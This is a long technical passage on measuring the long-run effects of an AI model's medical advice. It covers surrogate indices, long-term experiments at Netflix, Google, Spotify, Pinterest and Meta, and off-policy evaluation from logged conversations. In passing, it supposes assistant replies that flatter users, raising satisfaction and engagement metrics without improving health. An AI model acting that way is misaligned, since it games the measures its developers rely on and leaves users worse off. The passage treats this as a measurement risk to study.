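|---|---|---|
| Refill, with both assumptions true | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Refill, but reply B also gets doses adjusted | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| Refill, but the old records come from a closely monitored clinic | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Refill, but refillers also have healthier habits | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Satisfaction | −0.04 | 0.16 |

### Nine years of employment from 18 months of data

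Athey and colleagues tested their method on an experiment whose long-run results they already knew. The experiment was a randomized trial of GAIN, a 1980s California program that helped people on welfare find work. The researchers treated Riverside County, with 5,445 participants, as the new experiment and set aside its long-term outcomes. For the old records, they used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the program.

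Over nine years, GAIN raised the share of Riverside participants employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Averaging the effect over those six quarters gives 11.7 points, which is far too high because the benefit faded.

With three quarters of data the index gave 4.2 points, and an analyst working in real time, without the nine-year answer, couldn't have been sure that six quarters were enough. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the index was partly predicting data it already contained. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) used the same experiment with a harder target, employment in the final year. Its preferred estimate got closer to the truth as the early data increased from 16 to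 32 quarters.

The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. Among people with similar backgrounds and the same employment record over the first six quarters, the employment rate over nine years was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a larger gap than chance would explain. The index's estimate was still close to the actual effect. But when Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so most of the index's precision came from that assumption. They propose that researchers build a public library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies. Advice from AI assistants would need its own entries, and the trials described earlier haven't yet produced the refill or blood pressure data to start one.

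### Nine trials and a consistent underestimate

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine development trials that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. For each trial, they predicted the late outcomes from earlier surveys and compared the estimated effects with the real ones.

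All ten versions of the index underestimated the effect, by an average of 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The true effect averaged 0.105, so the index missed roughly half to two-thirds of it. Comparability was unlikely to be the main problem, because the models were fitted on each trial's own control group.

They suggest two causes. Some benefits reach the late outcome by routes the surveys didn't measure, such as social and emotional skills. Prediction models also pull estimates toward the average, which narrows the predicted gap between the groups.

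Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is fair for beneficial treatments on average, but errors varied so much between cases that some estimates were too high. It is wrong for estimates of harm, because bad advice will look less harmful than it is if the index shrinks effects toward zero.

Models that predicted individuals' late outcomes more accurately did not estimate treatment effects more accurately. A model could forecast blood pressure well from people's weight at day 30 and still miss the AI reply's entire effect on it. Errors averaged 0.107 for treatments that had several parts or content that varied from person to person, and 0.059 for simpler ones. An assistant's advice belongs in the first group, though with only 16 treatments the difference could be chance.

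Combining many early signs can reduce the shrinkage. Lal and colleagues assume that a hidden state drives the late outcome, such as whether the person is really taking the tablets, and that early signs measure it imperfectly. In the simplest case, with k equally noisy signs and independent errors, the index recovers this fraction of the true effect:

kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

Here σ_S² is the variance of the hidden state between people, and σ_E² is the variance of the noise in each sign. If the two are equal, one sign recovers half of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. Reply B's advantage of 0.16 would appear as 0.08 with one sign, 0.128 with four and 0.144 with nine.

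Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which keeps every early sign but shrinks the weights. In their simulations with five hidden states, it did better than using only the ten signs with the largest weights. That method became less accurate as more signs were available, because some of the apparent links were due to chance. But the formula assumes that a reply changes the signs only by changing the hidden state. Flattery could raise satisfaction, trust and willingness to return at once without leading anyone to take a tablet, and averaging the three would not remove the resulting error.

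### Tests at Netflix

Technology companies have many more experiments to check surrogates against. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 test arms from 200 Netflix experiments. Each arm is a version of a recommendation algorithm given to a random group of members. They predicted each arm's average effect over 63 days, using only the outcome's first 14 daily values as early signs. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls the simplest version of this idea an "autosurrogate".

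Zhang and colleagues report that the prediction and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. A rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed with the measurement about 79% of the time, because that share of arms had no clear effect at 63 days. The prediction showed no clear effect in about 86.5% of arms, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 95% agreement.

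The index had 79% precision and 65% recall. That is, 79% of the arms it would have launched also won on the 63-day measurement, and it would have launched 65% of the arms that won at 63 days. None of the arms it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful. The abstract reports the first two figures as "79% and 65% recall", but the body of the paper shows that the first is precision.

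Netflix can tolerate missing a third of the winners. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for it, and shorter tests leave room to run them. Advice about medicines is a harder case because a refill on day 30 isn't part of a blood pressure reading on day 90, whereas the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average and make up 22% of it.

Past experiments can also make a bad surrogate look good. By luck, one group may contain more enthusiastic viewers, who click more and keep their subscriptions longer. Clicks will then seem to predict retention in that experiment, even if changes that raise clicks do nothing for retention. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) deal with this by randomly splitting each experiment's users, choosing the winning arm with one part and measuring its effect on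 the real target with the rest. On 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated that a new decision rule with a better surrogate would have increased gains in the real target by 33%, though chance could explain the improvement (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09).

If the experiment also measures the real target, there is no need to rely on the surrogate alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, bases decisions on a weighted average,

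a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the target)

and derives the best weight a from past experiments. The weight on the proxy falls as experiments grow, because a large experiment can measure the target well enough by itself. In 15 Netflix tests with clicks as the proxy and plays as the target, clicks got 52% of the weight at the median size of about 5 million users per group. At 25 million, plays got about 90%.

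In Chou's simulations, relying on the proxy alone became riskier as the experiments included more users. With enough users, even a tiny effect on clicks is statistically significant, whether or not plays change. A company with millions of users could likewise become very confident that a reply raises refills and still be wrong about the reply's effect on blood pressure.

### Groups for whom the surrogate fails

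A surrogate that works on average may give the wrong answer for some users. For people who have fallen before, a refill may mean another month of dizziness and a higher chance of a fracture. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, scores a proxy with

R = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F)

where C measures how closely effects on the proxy and the late outcome correlate across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is how often the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is how often the proxy's effect within a segment of users has the opposite sign to the overall late effect.

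Amudala applied the score to simulated experiments built from two public datasets. For the best proxies, the fragility rate was 13% in advertising and 68% in video recommendation. Decisions based on the proxy agreed with decisions based on the late outcome 98.4% of the time, but a rule that launched everything would have done just as well, because the late outcome favored launching in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones. The 50 advertising experiments were also random subsets of a single trial, so they can't show whether the proxy works for different treatments.

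The fragility rate compares the proxy in each segment with the late effect across all users, so a segment that the treatment harms counts as fragile even when the proxy correctly detects the harm. For advice, it would be better to compare early and late effects within the same group, such as people with previous falls, and to allow for noise in small groups.

### Accepting or rejecting a surrogate for advice

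A developer could decide whether to trust a surrogate as follows:

1. List the routes by which a reply could affect the outcome, and find an early measure for each. For the tablets, these would include dose changes and home blood pressure readings as well as refills. Don't use any measure alone that a reply can raise without helping the person, such as satisfaction.
2. Gather past randomized comparisons of replies that followed users to day 90. If there are none, run some before using the index to make decisions.
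3. Leave out one comparison at a time, fit the index on the others, and predict the result of the one left out. Count how often the index picks the worse reply and record the size and direction of its errors. Where the same users would influence both the choice and the check, split them as Chou and colleagues do.
4. Set the limits before seeing the results, and apply them separately to the groups most likely to differ. The limit should be strictest for replies that look better on the index and turn out to be harmful.
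5. In every later experiment, follow a random sample of users to day 90 anyway.

Liu and colleagues' method can use that last sample. It starts from an estimate that relates early signs to the late outcome separately for each treatment, so it doesn't assume surrogacy. In the dose example, it could estimate that 85% of those who refill after reply B have controlled blood pressure, and so give about 0.805 instead of 0.76. It switches to an estimate that does assume surrogacy only if the gain in precision seems to outweigh the added bias.

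Checking a surrogate closely takes many users. To detect the difference between 80% and 85% among people who refill, a developer would need about 900 refillers per group, or 1,000 users with reply B and 1,800 with reply A. Measuring reply B's whole effect on blood pressure takes only about 130 users per group. For a single comparison with a 90-day outcome, waiting is easier. A surrogate is worthwhile if the developer will reuse it for many versions of the assistant, or if the outcome is as late and rare as a stroke.

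A new assistant may also behave unlike anything in the old data. One warning is a combination of early signs that the old records rarely or never contain, because the model then has little or no data to base its prediction on. The prediction can also be wrong when the early signs are familiar. Suppose a new assistant reorders everyone's tablets automatically, but half of the users still stop taking them. Every pharmacy record shows an ordinary refill, so the index is 0.80, higher than for reply B. The true chance of controlled blood pressure is 0.60, the same as after reply A.

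The developer therefore has to compare what the assistants do as well as the early signs. If the new assistant can take actions the old ones couldn't, or gives a kind of advice they never gave, the developer should not use the old index to decide whether to launch it. Estimators that combine surrogates with logged replies can't help if the logs contain nothing similar. The developer should instead limit the new assistant to a randomized trial with safety checks, follow users to day 90, and refit the index on the results. For the assistant that reorders tablets, the refitted index would need a measure of whether people take the tablets, such as pill counts.

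## What recommender systems teach about long-run effects

Few medical trials can follow as many people for 90 days as a large recommender system routinely does. The same people return to a feed, shop or music service for years. A change that increases clicks this week can lead people to click less by next month, so the builders of these systems encountered the difference between immediate and later effects well before chatbots gave medical advice.

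*Evaluating for the long term*, an August 2026 report on industry practice, collects what people who build recommender systems think they have learned. Its organizers drafted a list of propositions, then spent a day revising it with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to predict, from a seven-day test of a new ranking algorithm, how many people would use the service each day six months later. Chatbot companies may face a similar problem whenever they change a model or its instructions.

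### What practitioners agree and disagree about

Participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft, for example, found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The size of an effect is less stable. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a one-week test captures only about 15% of the full effect.

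This agreement is weak evidence about advice because it compares a metric with the same metric later, such as this week's visits with next summer's. The reversal in the tablets example is between two different measures, satisfaction and blood pressure. Participants also said that reversals are more common for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Replies A and B differ mainly in quality, so they seem closer to these exceptions. Companies also usually stop an experiment early if it is going badly, so there are few long records of harmful changes.

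Participants disagreed about novelty effects, in which people react strongly to a change at first because it is new. One platform discards the first few days of data for this reason, but some participants thought novelty would seldom change a decision. They also disagreed about surrogates for long-term outcomes that are fitted to old records. Many doubted the assumptions behind them, but two organizations reported that the surrogates usually led to the same launch decisions as the real outcomes.

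Most participants thought a surrogate works only for the kind of experiment it came from, though at least one believed a broad measure could serve several kinds. One participant described how a surrogate can fail. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before.

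### Holdbacks

The participants agreed, whatever their views on surrogates, that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. One way to run one is with a *holdback*, a random group of users whom a company keeps on the old version to measure long-run effects. Collis describes a holdback at Facebook in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Users in the holdback get none of the changes the company is testing, so comparing them with other users measures the combined effect of many changes.

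*Evaluating for the long term* gathers several cases in which a long comparison told a different story from a short one.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends people only the relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, time spent is higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removes some quality checks from the ranking for a random group | After a month, activity is higher by most measures | After two years, activity is lower |
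| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is 0.5% lower | After three months, watch time is higher than in the holdback |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users rise by 7% | The gain shrinks to 2.5% |

The Facebook quality checks are the closest parallel to advice. The most important ones penalized clickbait and pages built to carry ads. After a month without them, people were seeing about 0.4% more items, and an analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the checks reduced activity. These cases don't show how common reversals are, because companies and researchers are more likely to publish the surprising ones.

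A company can also cut notifications without waiting a year, if it estimates how much difference each one would make. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram stopped choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, because many people who click would have opened the app anyway. Instagram instead sent the notifications it estimated would have a large effect. It sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. For the person with the tablets, a reminder to call the pharmacist is similarly wasted if they were about to call.

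A developer could keep a small random share of users on an old assistant for a year and compare their health with everyone else's. This would show whether a year of updates had helped, but not which update was responsible. To find that out, the developer could withhold each of the largest changes from a separate group, but it would then have to maintain several old versions. It would also have to fix dangerous replies in the old version as soon as anyone found them, which would make the two groups more alike. And it would have to follow up with people who stopped using the assistant, since they may have left because of bad advice.

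### How Google measured what users had learned

A long experiment mixes the immediate effect of a change with the effect of users learning from it. If a search engine shows more ads, clicks rise at once because there are more to click on. Over the following months, people who find the ads unhelpful may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness* and the opposite change *ads sightedness*.

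Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they isolated the learned change. This change is usually much smaller than the direct effect, which drifts with the seasons and with other updates. They found it basically impossible to correct for that drift with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

Their first method adds a *post-period*. For several months, one group of users gets the old version and another gets the new one. Then, in the post-period, both groups get the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what they experienced earlier. But this method gives no result until the main experiment is over.

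The second method adds a group that Google draws afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally get the old version. This group and the long-term group both get the new version that day, but only the long-term group has had months to get used to it, so researchers can compare the two to track the learning as it happens.

Reply C, the alarming reply that controls blood pressure well at first but costs the assistant half of its users' trust, shows what these methods would find. Suppose the same people have the problem twice, and the assistant can change its reply in between. With the trust figures used earlier, the chance of controlled blood pressure after the second episode is:

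| | Reply B the second time | Reply C the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Reply B the first time | 0.752 | 0.782 |
| Reply C the first time | 0.680 | 0.696 |

Among people who got B the first time, switching to C raises the chance by 0.030, which is the direct effect. Among people who get C the second time, having also had it the first time lowers the chance by 0.086, which is the effect of lost trust. The two effects sum to the full loss of 0.056 from using C both times instead of B. Measuring the effect of lost trust in a post-period where everyone gets B would give a slightly smaller figure, 0.072, because users lose less by ignoring B than by ignoring C.

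Google used the second method on ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove the change. As a result, Google gave more weight to quality in its ad auction and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and O'Brien say benefited both users and the business.

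Even Google had little data for this work because each study took about three months and produced one data point, so the researchers preferred simple models they could interpret. Those models predicted the effects of changes in ad quality well, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

Both methods need adjusting for advice. After months of reply A, some people will have stopped their tablets, so a difference in blood pressure during a post-period would reflect their health as well as their trust. Drawing a fresh group each day can't work for an outcome that takes 90 days, but it could work for one that happens the same day. If long-term users of a new assistant are less likely than first-day users to follow the same suggestion to call a pharmacist, they have probably learned to trust it less.

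### Learning from the first days of a two-month outcome

Google had to wait for its users to change. Spotify, the audio streaming service, had to wait for its outcome. It wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. In a later description of the system, the score for recommending a new show is

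P(tries the show | sees it) × E[days of listening in the next 60 | tries it]

In an invented example, a show that 10% of people try and then play on three days scores 0.3, while one that 5% try and then play on twelve days scores 0.6 and ranks higher. In one A/B test, Spotify's long-term approach raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected.

To judge a recommendation, the system counts only later listening to the recommended show, rather than estimating the effect on a person's total use of Spotify. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating that broader effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In their offline experiments, specialized modeling of listening to the show cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. That is a good reason for an evaluator of medical advice to measure tablet-taking and blood pressure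 before general well-being. But a narrow outcome misses side effects, such as a new podcast that replaces one the person liked more.

The original system also had nothing to say about a new show until 60 days after people first tried it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, removed most of this delay. ("Bandit" is the name for a learning problem in which an algorithm must try options to find out how good they are.) Their method works as follows:

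1. Use past shows to learn how many people usually listen on each of the 60 days, and how listening on early days goes together with listening on later ones.
2. Give each new show a forecast based on that history, with a wide margin of uncertainty.
3. Update the forecast every day with whatever each listener has done so far. Someone who found the show ten days ago contributes ten days of data.
4. Rank shows by their updated forecasts.

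Unlike a surrogate index, this method doesn't assume that early signs capture the whole effect. If a show starts well and then loses its audience, the forecast falls as data from later days arrives.

Researchers at Spotify compared four approaches in simulations built from real listening records for 200 shows. An algorithm that rated shows by whether people returned on the second day kept making poor choices no matter how long it ran. One that waited for the full outcome did about as badly until day 60, then improved. The new method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical algorithm given all 60 days of data at once. However, when its starting estimates were uninformative instead of based on past shows, it did no better than the algorithm that waited.

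An A/B test then compared the new method with the earlier system, which waited 60 days, across hundreds of millions of users over two months. Both groups saw about the same number of recommendations for recent shows, but each recommendation led to over 50% more days of listening with the new method. Across all shows, the gain was 7%. Users in the new method's group tried slightly fewer of the shows they saw overall, so a team that judged the system by first listens might have rejected it.

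A developer could use the same idea to update a blood pressure forecast as refills, pill counts and early cuff readings arrive. The forecast would probably be less accurate than Spotify's, because Spotify's early data, like Netflix's, are already part of the outcome being predicted. Spotify could also learn from many past shows that people had followed for two months, and no comparable history exists for AI advice.

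### Early signs that change direction

Choosing which early signs to use is harder when there are hundreds of them. Pinterest, where people browse and save images, had this problem when it wanted to reward recommendations that bring people back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviors on a given day that predicted at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people became that active.

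The team started with 174 measures of behavior and combined them into about a thousand. It calculated each one in two ways. The first compared a person's activity that day with their own past activity. The second accounted for how many images the person saw by dividing their actions by that number, then subtracting their usual rate.

The number of clicks and the click rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone normally sees 50 images and clicks on 5, a rate of 10%. If they see 200 one day and click on 12, their clicks more than double, but their rate falls to 6%.

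| Behavior | Link with later activity | Link after controlling for exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Positive | Negative |
| Light browsing across many subjects | Positive | Negative |
| Saving images | Positive | Positive |
| Deep exploration across many subjects | Positive | Positive |

Clicks and light browsing probably looked useful mainly because people who see more images do more of everything. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by counting thank-yous, since someone who sends forty messages has more chances to say thank you than someone who sends four.

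The signs that remain after controlling for exposure may not cause people to return. Someone planning a wedding may save more images and also come back more often, whatever Pinterest recommends. The adjustment can also hide a real benefit. If a good recommendation leads someone to look at more images, dividing by the number of images removes part of its effect. The prediction model was also only modestly accurate, since given one person who became active and one who didn't, it would rank them correctly about 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

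Pinterest therefore used the screening to choose what to test. Rewarding the recommendations that led to deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

A second reward at Pinterest penalized recommendations that people opened and left within a second. Results on the home page improved overall, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. One threshold did not suit everyone, and the change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the site. Pinterest lowered the threshold to half a second for less active users, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both them and more active users. A new style of medical advice could likewise help regular users of an assistant while failing people who rarely use it.

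### Predicting a chatbot experiment before running it

Pinterest still had to show each candidate to real users. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to predict the result beforehand for a chat assistant, because each experiment took seven days and the company had more candidates than it could test. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, they used old conversations to train a model to predict whether a user would return within six hours. Each new assistant then answered the same 4,832 prompts, and the model scored the answers. A formula predicted the experiment's result from the difference in scores between the new and current assistants and three other facts known before launch, including whether the new assistant's model was in a higher or lower capability tier.

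Li and colleagues tested the predictions against 489 comparisons from 27 randomized experiments. Their main test used the last 113 comparisons, from eight experiments that ran after they had finalized the formula. For each one, the predictor could forecast a rise in engagement, forecast a fall, or make no prediction.

They summarized the results with F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the predictor's calls that were right. *Recall* is the share of real effects that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

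F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the predictor's 75 predictions, 58 matched a statistically significant effect in the experiments, for a precision of 77.3%. There were 68 significant effects in all, so recall was 85.3% and F1 was 81.1%. The raw score alone reached an F1 of only 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction for 31 effects, while the full predictor made no such mistakes.

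Most of this gap comes from comparisons between models in different capability tiers, where the raw score nearly always predicted the wrong direction and including the tier corrected it. In the 78 comparisons between models in the same tier, F1 was 66.7% for the full predictor and 63.0% for the raw score, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta mostly uses the predictor to compare versions of one model or sets of instructions, and these comparisons are usually within one tier. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the predictor performs in its most common use. Li and colleagues point this out, and they also disclose that they chose to split the results by tier after seeing them.

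F1 also doesn't measure whether the target is worth predicting. The target here was engagement over seven days, and the model behind the score was trained to predict returns within six hours. Suppose 30% of users return within six hours of reply A, some of them because they are worried about having stopped their tablets. Only 15% return that soon after reply B, because many users are waiting to hear from a pharmacist. A predictor with an F1 of 100% would correctly forecast that A brings more people back, and a company that followed it would choose A even though it leaves fewer people with controlled blood pressure. Li and colleagues write that engagement is not user welfare and that nobody should use the predictor alone to approve a launch.

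### Using these methods for advice

Meta's way of checking its predictor is more useful for advice than the predictor itself. A developer who had already checked a surrogate for blood pressure against past trials could then, like Meta, fix the formula and record its forecasts before each new trial. The developer should report results separately for different kinds of change, as Li and colleagues did with capability tiers. This would be slow, because a company that could run three 90-day trials at a time would need more than two years to complete 27 trials.

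Recommender companies can also see the outcomes they care about. Spotify knows whether someone played a podcast on day 60, but an assistant's developer can find out whether someone took a tablet this morning only by asking or by getting permission to use pharmacy and health records. People who rarely use the assistant are the easiest to miss. Short experiments on platforms already overrepresent the most active users, and someone who asks one question about dizziness and never returns would hardly appear in the data.

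Return visits also can't stand in for the missing outcome. The women in the Mexican trial were still benefiting from Mindsurf after most of them had stopped opening it. A fall in return visits can still be a useful warning of lost trust, provided the developer finds out why people left.

Spotify's method also benefits from a fixed list of items, which an assistant lacks. Thousands of people try the same podcast, so evidence about it builds up. An assistant writes a new reply each time, and two people with the same question seldom get the same words. A developer could sort replies into types, such as "call first" and "a break is reasonable", and collect outcomes for each type. But a reply that mentions the pharmacist only in its last line, after three paragraphs of reassurance, might count as "call first" and still have much the same effect as reply A. Randomly assigning people to one of two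 assistants avoids the sorting, but the result is then the combined effect of all the differences between the assistants.

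## Estimating a new assistant's effects from old logs

An assistant that has been in use for a year has usually given several kinds of reply to the same question. If its developer also knows how the users were doing 90 days later, those records can help predict a new assistant's effects before anyone uses it. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and the old assistant's way of choosing replies is called the *logging policy*.

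### Reweighting old conversations

Suppose the logging policy answers the question about dizziness and tablets with reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, at random. A new assistant would give A 10% of the time and B 90%. A typical set of 1,000 logged conversations would look like this:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations | 800 | 200 |
| Users with controlled blood pressure at day 90 | 480 | 152 |
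| Chance of the reply under the old assistant | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of the reply under the new assistant | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Importance weight | 0.125 | 4.5 |

Under the old assistant, 632 of the 1,000 users have controlled blood pressure, or 0.632. To estimate the figure for the new one, the developer gives each conversation an *importance weight*, which is how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to give the recorded reply:

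w = π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

Here a is the reply, x is everything the assistant knew about the user when it replied, and π₀ and π₁ give the chances of that reply under the old and new policies. The weighted average is

(480 × 0.125 + 152 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 0.744

which matches the true value, 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.76.

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts blood pressure from the user and the reply, then average its predictions over the replies the new assistant would give. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls this the direct method. The model may be wrong about replies the old assistant seldom gave, and the new assistant may give those most often. Weighting is usually less biased, but a few heavily weighted conversations can dominate the result, so its estimates vary more from one set of logs to another.

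The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. For each logged conversation it calculates

predicted outcome under the new policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the recorded reply)

and then averages the results. Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.60 after reply A but predicts only 0.66 after reply B. The direct method gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.66 = 0.654. In the logs, outcomes after B are 0.10 better than predicted. B makes up a fifth of the logs and has a weight of 4.5, so the correction is 0.20 × 4.5 × 0.10 = 0.09, which brings the estimate back to 0.744.

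The estimator also works in the opposite case, where the prediction model is right but the logs give the wrong probabilities for the old assistant's replies. For example, the logs might list its chance of giving reply A as 0.60 and reply B as 0.40.

| Estimate of the new assistant's value | Nothing wrong | Wrong predictions | Wrong reply chances | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.744 | 0.654 | 0.744 | 0.654 |
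| Importance weighting | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Doubly robust | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.699 |

A good prediction model also makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 logs, importance weighting alone has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10, nearly as large as the improvement to be detected (0.112). The doubly robust estimate has a margin of about 0.05.

### What the logs have to contain

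These calculations work only if four things are true of the logs:

1. The developer knows how likely the old assistant was to give each recorded reply. Dudík and colleagues describe the ideal as "perfect logging", in which the system saves the probability at the time.
2. The old and new replies overlap. If the new assistant might give a reply, the old one must sometimes have given it to similar users.
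3. Nothing missing from the logs influenced both the reply and the outcome.
4. Each outcome is linked to the conversation that came before it.

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that weak overlap makes weighted estimates noisier and forces prediction models to extrapolate. The doubly robust estimator can't fix this, because the logs contain no errors to correct for a reply that never appears in them.

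A cause missing from the logs can reverse the estimated effect. Suppose the old assistant could read saved notes about a user's health and gave reply B mostly to people in poor health, but the logs omit the notes. B would then appear to cause the poor health. Developers can avoid this problem more easily than medical researchers, because an assistant responds only to its input, which the developer can save in full, while a doctor may notice something that never reaches the patient's record. Users can still bias the comparison by asking for new replies until they get one they like, since the final reply then depends on what they already wanted to do.

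The link to outcomes is probably the hardest to get, because it depends on users agreeing to share their health data.

### Why long horizons defeat the method

Conversations with very unequal weights carry less information than their number suggests. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the tablets example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²), or about 246. The 1,000 logs are roughly as informative about the new assistant as 246 conversations with it would be.

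Now suppose blood pressure depends on five replies over several weeks, and the assistant chooses between A and B independently each time. A sequence's weight is the product of the weights of its five replies. The average squared weight rises from about 4.06 to about 1,107, so 1,000 logged sequences provide as much information as 0.9 of a sequence collected with the new assistant.

The new assistant would give B all five times to 59% of users, while the old one did so for only 1 in 3,125. A set of 1,000 logs has a 73% chance of containing no user who got B all five times. If one does appear, that user gets a weight of 1,845 and largely determines the estimate.

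*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the *curse of horizon*. One common response is to weight each reward only by the choices made before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that this doesn't always reduce the variance when the horizon is finite. This weighting can't help here because the only reward, blood pressure on day 90, comes after all five choices.

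*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes *marginalized* weighting, which is based on how much more often the new policy would bring people into each state than the old one did, rather than how much more likely it is to produce each whole sequence. For example, the old policy might usually move people clockwise around a circle of places, while the new one moves them counterclockwise with the same probability. Their sequences look very different, but over time both policies visit every place equally often. With marginalized weighting, each step needs only its own weight, however long the sequence is.

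In exchange, the developer has to estimate how often the new policy would reach each state, using only data from the old policy. The recorded state must also contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. This assumption is doubtful for advice, because the user's trust affects their next decision and the assistant can't observe it.

Treating the whole conversation history as the state doesn't solve this, because the weights then cover entire histories again and grow exponentially, as Zhang and Jiang (2025) point out in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*. They studied new policies that respond to the history, as every chat assistant does. A *model-free* method uses only what the new policy would do in the recorded histories, and they proved that no such method can guarantee an accurate estimate from a reasonable amount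 of data under the usual assumptions about coverage.

A *model-based* method can estimate the new assistant's effects in some of these cases. It learns from the logs how users change and respond, then runs the new assistant on the learned model. If the old assistant also responded to the history, Zhang and Jiang's guarantee requires that each new observation reveal something about the hidden state and that the candidate models include the true one. Nobody can be sure of the second condition when modeling people. Model-based methods therefore avoid unstable weights but risk using a wrong model, which is also the main risk with simulated users.

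### Why free text makes overlap worse

So far, the assistant has had only two possible replies. A real assistant writes text, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a new model is 5% less likely than the old one to choose each word of a particular 200-word reply. The reply's weight is then 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, even if the new model would give the same advice in other words.

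*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows how quickly the effective sample size falls when the new policy writes several answers to a math problem and keeps the one with the highest score. The effective sample size was 3,973 problems with a single answer, about 25 with the best of 256, and about 10 with the best of 512.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested importance weighting on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots on Chatbot Arena. They used one model's replies to estimate the quality of four assistants, treating GPT-5's scores as the true quality. One of the four was the same model with the same instructions, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the prompts. It was 26%, apparently because the reported word probabilities were unreliable.

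Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing made the weights more equal but did not add replies like those the new models would write. For the models that really differed, only 19% to 49% of the old replies fell in the region where 90% of the new model's replies would be. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logs alone only when this share is at least 70%.

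Rankings were much better, with 94% of pairs correct, when a cheaper AI judge scored newly generated replies after being calibrated on a sample of GPT-5's scores. This method works when a judge can assess quality by reading the reply. It isn't enough to estimate effects on users' blood pressure, because nobody has acted on the new replies yet.

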